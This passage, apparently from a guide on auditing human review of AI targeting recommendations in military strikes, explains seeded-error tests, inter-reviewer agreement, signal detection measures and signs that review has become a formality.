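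Small tests are poor at comparing two forms. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors with the old form and 45 of 50 with the new one, the estimated gain is ten percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of about four points to a gain of about 24. The unit would need about 200 seeded errors for each form to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise in the catch rate from 80 to 90 per cent. A single headquarters might take months to collect that many, so several should pool their results.

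### Two reviewers on the same file

Seeded errors cover only the faults that testers think of. In a second test, two reviewers assess the same real files without seeing each other's answers.

Raw agreement is misleading when reviewers approve nearly everything. Suppose two officers each review the same 100 files. Both approve 85, both reject five, and each rejects five that the other approves. They agree on 90 per cent of files. But because each approves 90 per cent, they would be expected to agree on 82 per cent even if they decided independently of the files' contents (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieve. Their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is moderate. Of the 15 files that at least one officer rejected, they agreed on only five. The unit should look at the other ten first, because they will show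 which question the officers read differently.

Comparing two reviewers' findings can also help estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose one officer finds 20 genuine faults in a batch, the other finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. The second officer found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60 per cent. If her 15 are also 60 per cent of all the faults in the batch, the total is 25. Together they found 23, so about two remain. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

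The estimate fails if both officers tend to miss the same faults, for instance because they consult the same outdated database. High agreement shows that a form produces consistent answers, but checking whether those answers are right requires a test with known answers.

### Why more rejections need not mean better judgement

After a bad strike, a unit may warn its reviewers about the software and then cite a rise in rejections as proof that the reviewers have improved. In a hypothetical test, reviewers receive 20 false recommendations and 80 sound ones.

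| Condition | False ones caught (of 20) | Sound ones rejected (of 80) | All rejections | Discrimination (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 10 | 8 | 18 | 1.28 |
| After a warning about the software | 16 | 26 | 42 | 1.30 |
| With a better question set | 16 | 8 | 24 | 2.12 |
| Tossing a coin | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0 |

The last column uses a measure from signal detection theory to show how well reviewers distinguish false recommendations from sound ones, separately from how readily they reject recommendations in general. The calculation converts the share of false recommendations caught and the share of sound ones rejected into positions on a standard bell curve, then subtracts the second from the first. Before any change, the shares are 50 and 10 per cent, the positions are 0 and −1.28, and the difference is 1.28.

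The warning more than doubled the rejections by making reviewers more suspicious of every recommendation, but it did not help them tell false recommendations from sound ones. With the question set, they caught just as many false recommendations and rejected no more sound ones than before. The coin produced the most rejections.

The warning may still have been worthwhile. It stopped six more false recommendations but also 18 more sound ones, and a commander who considers a strike on a false target nine times as bad as a lost opportunity would accept that trade-off. But the tally omits further harm if the rejected files included correct warnings about civilians. Gaube and colleagues rank catching errors alone below catching them while also relying on sound output, because a person who intervenes can introduce new errors.

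A unit can therefore learn little from a rising or falling rejection rate alone. A very low rate can still be useful if someone has independently measured the software's errors. The classifier in the earlier example produced 36,700 flags, of which 9,700 were wrong. If reviewers rejected only 2 per cent of the flags, or 734, then at least 8,966 wrong flags got through, even if every rejection was correct.

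### Signs that a review has become a formality

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, which the unit should rule out before it blames the reviewers.

| Sign in the records | Innocent explanation | What to change if it doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| Officers approve files faster than anyone could read the questions | Staff answered most of them earlier | Cap the number of files per shift |
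| The same sentence appears in dozens of answers | The files concern the same site | Ask for a named source and date, and have auditors open a sample |
| Nobody opens the original image | The form already displays it | Show the image before the label |
| Rejections fall far below the known share of false recommendations | Analysts removed the bad ones first | Plant errors and give each reviewer the results |
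| The second reviewer always agrees | The files are easy | Hide the first answer and supply different evidence |
| Answers bear a later time than the approval | The network was slow | Lock the approval until the answers are saved |
| Answers that change after the AI's label appears always move towards it | The software had better evidence | Require new evidence for a change and send disputed files to someone else |
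| "Not enough time" never appears although the queue is full | Reviewers are coping | Find out what happens to officers who choose it |

Review times are easy to misread. An experienced officer may need 40 seconds for a file that takes a new one three minutes, and a file left open for ten minutes may only mean that the reviewer stepped away. If headquarters requires at least 60 seconds per file, officers can open a file, wait and click. Review times are most useful when compared with how often reviewers catch seeded errors. If reviewers catch 85 per cent of these errors when they take over two minutes and 40 per cent when they take less, the unit has a reason to slow down, though it should check whether the files reviewed quickly were harder.

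The commander should decide before the first test what happens if a unit does poorly. For example, a unit that catches fewer than a set share of seeded errors might handle half as many files until it passes. A commander who waits for the result will have to decide in the middle of a campaign, when cutting the number of files is least welcome.
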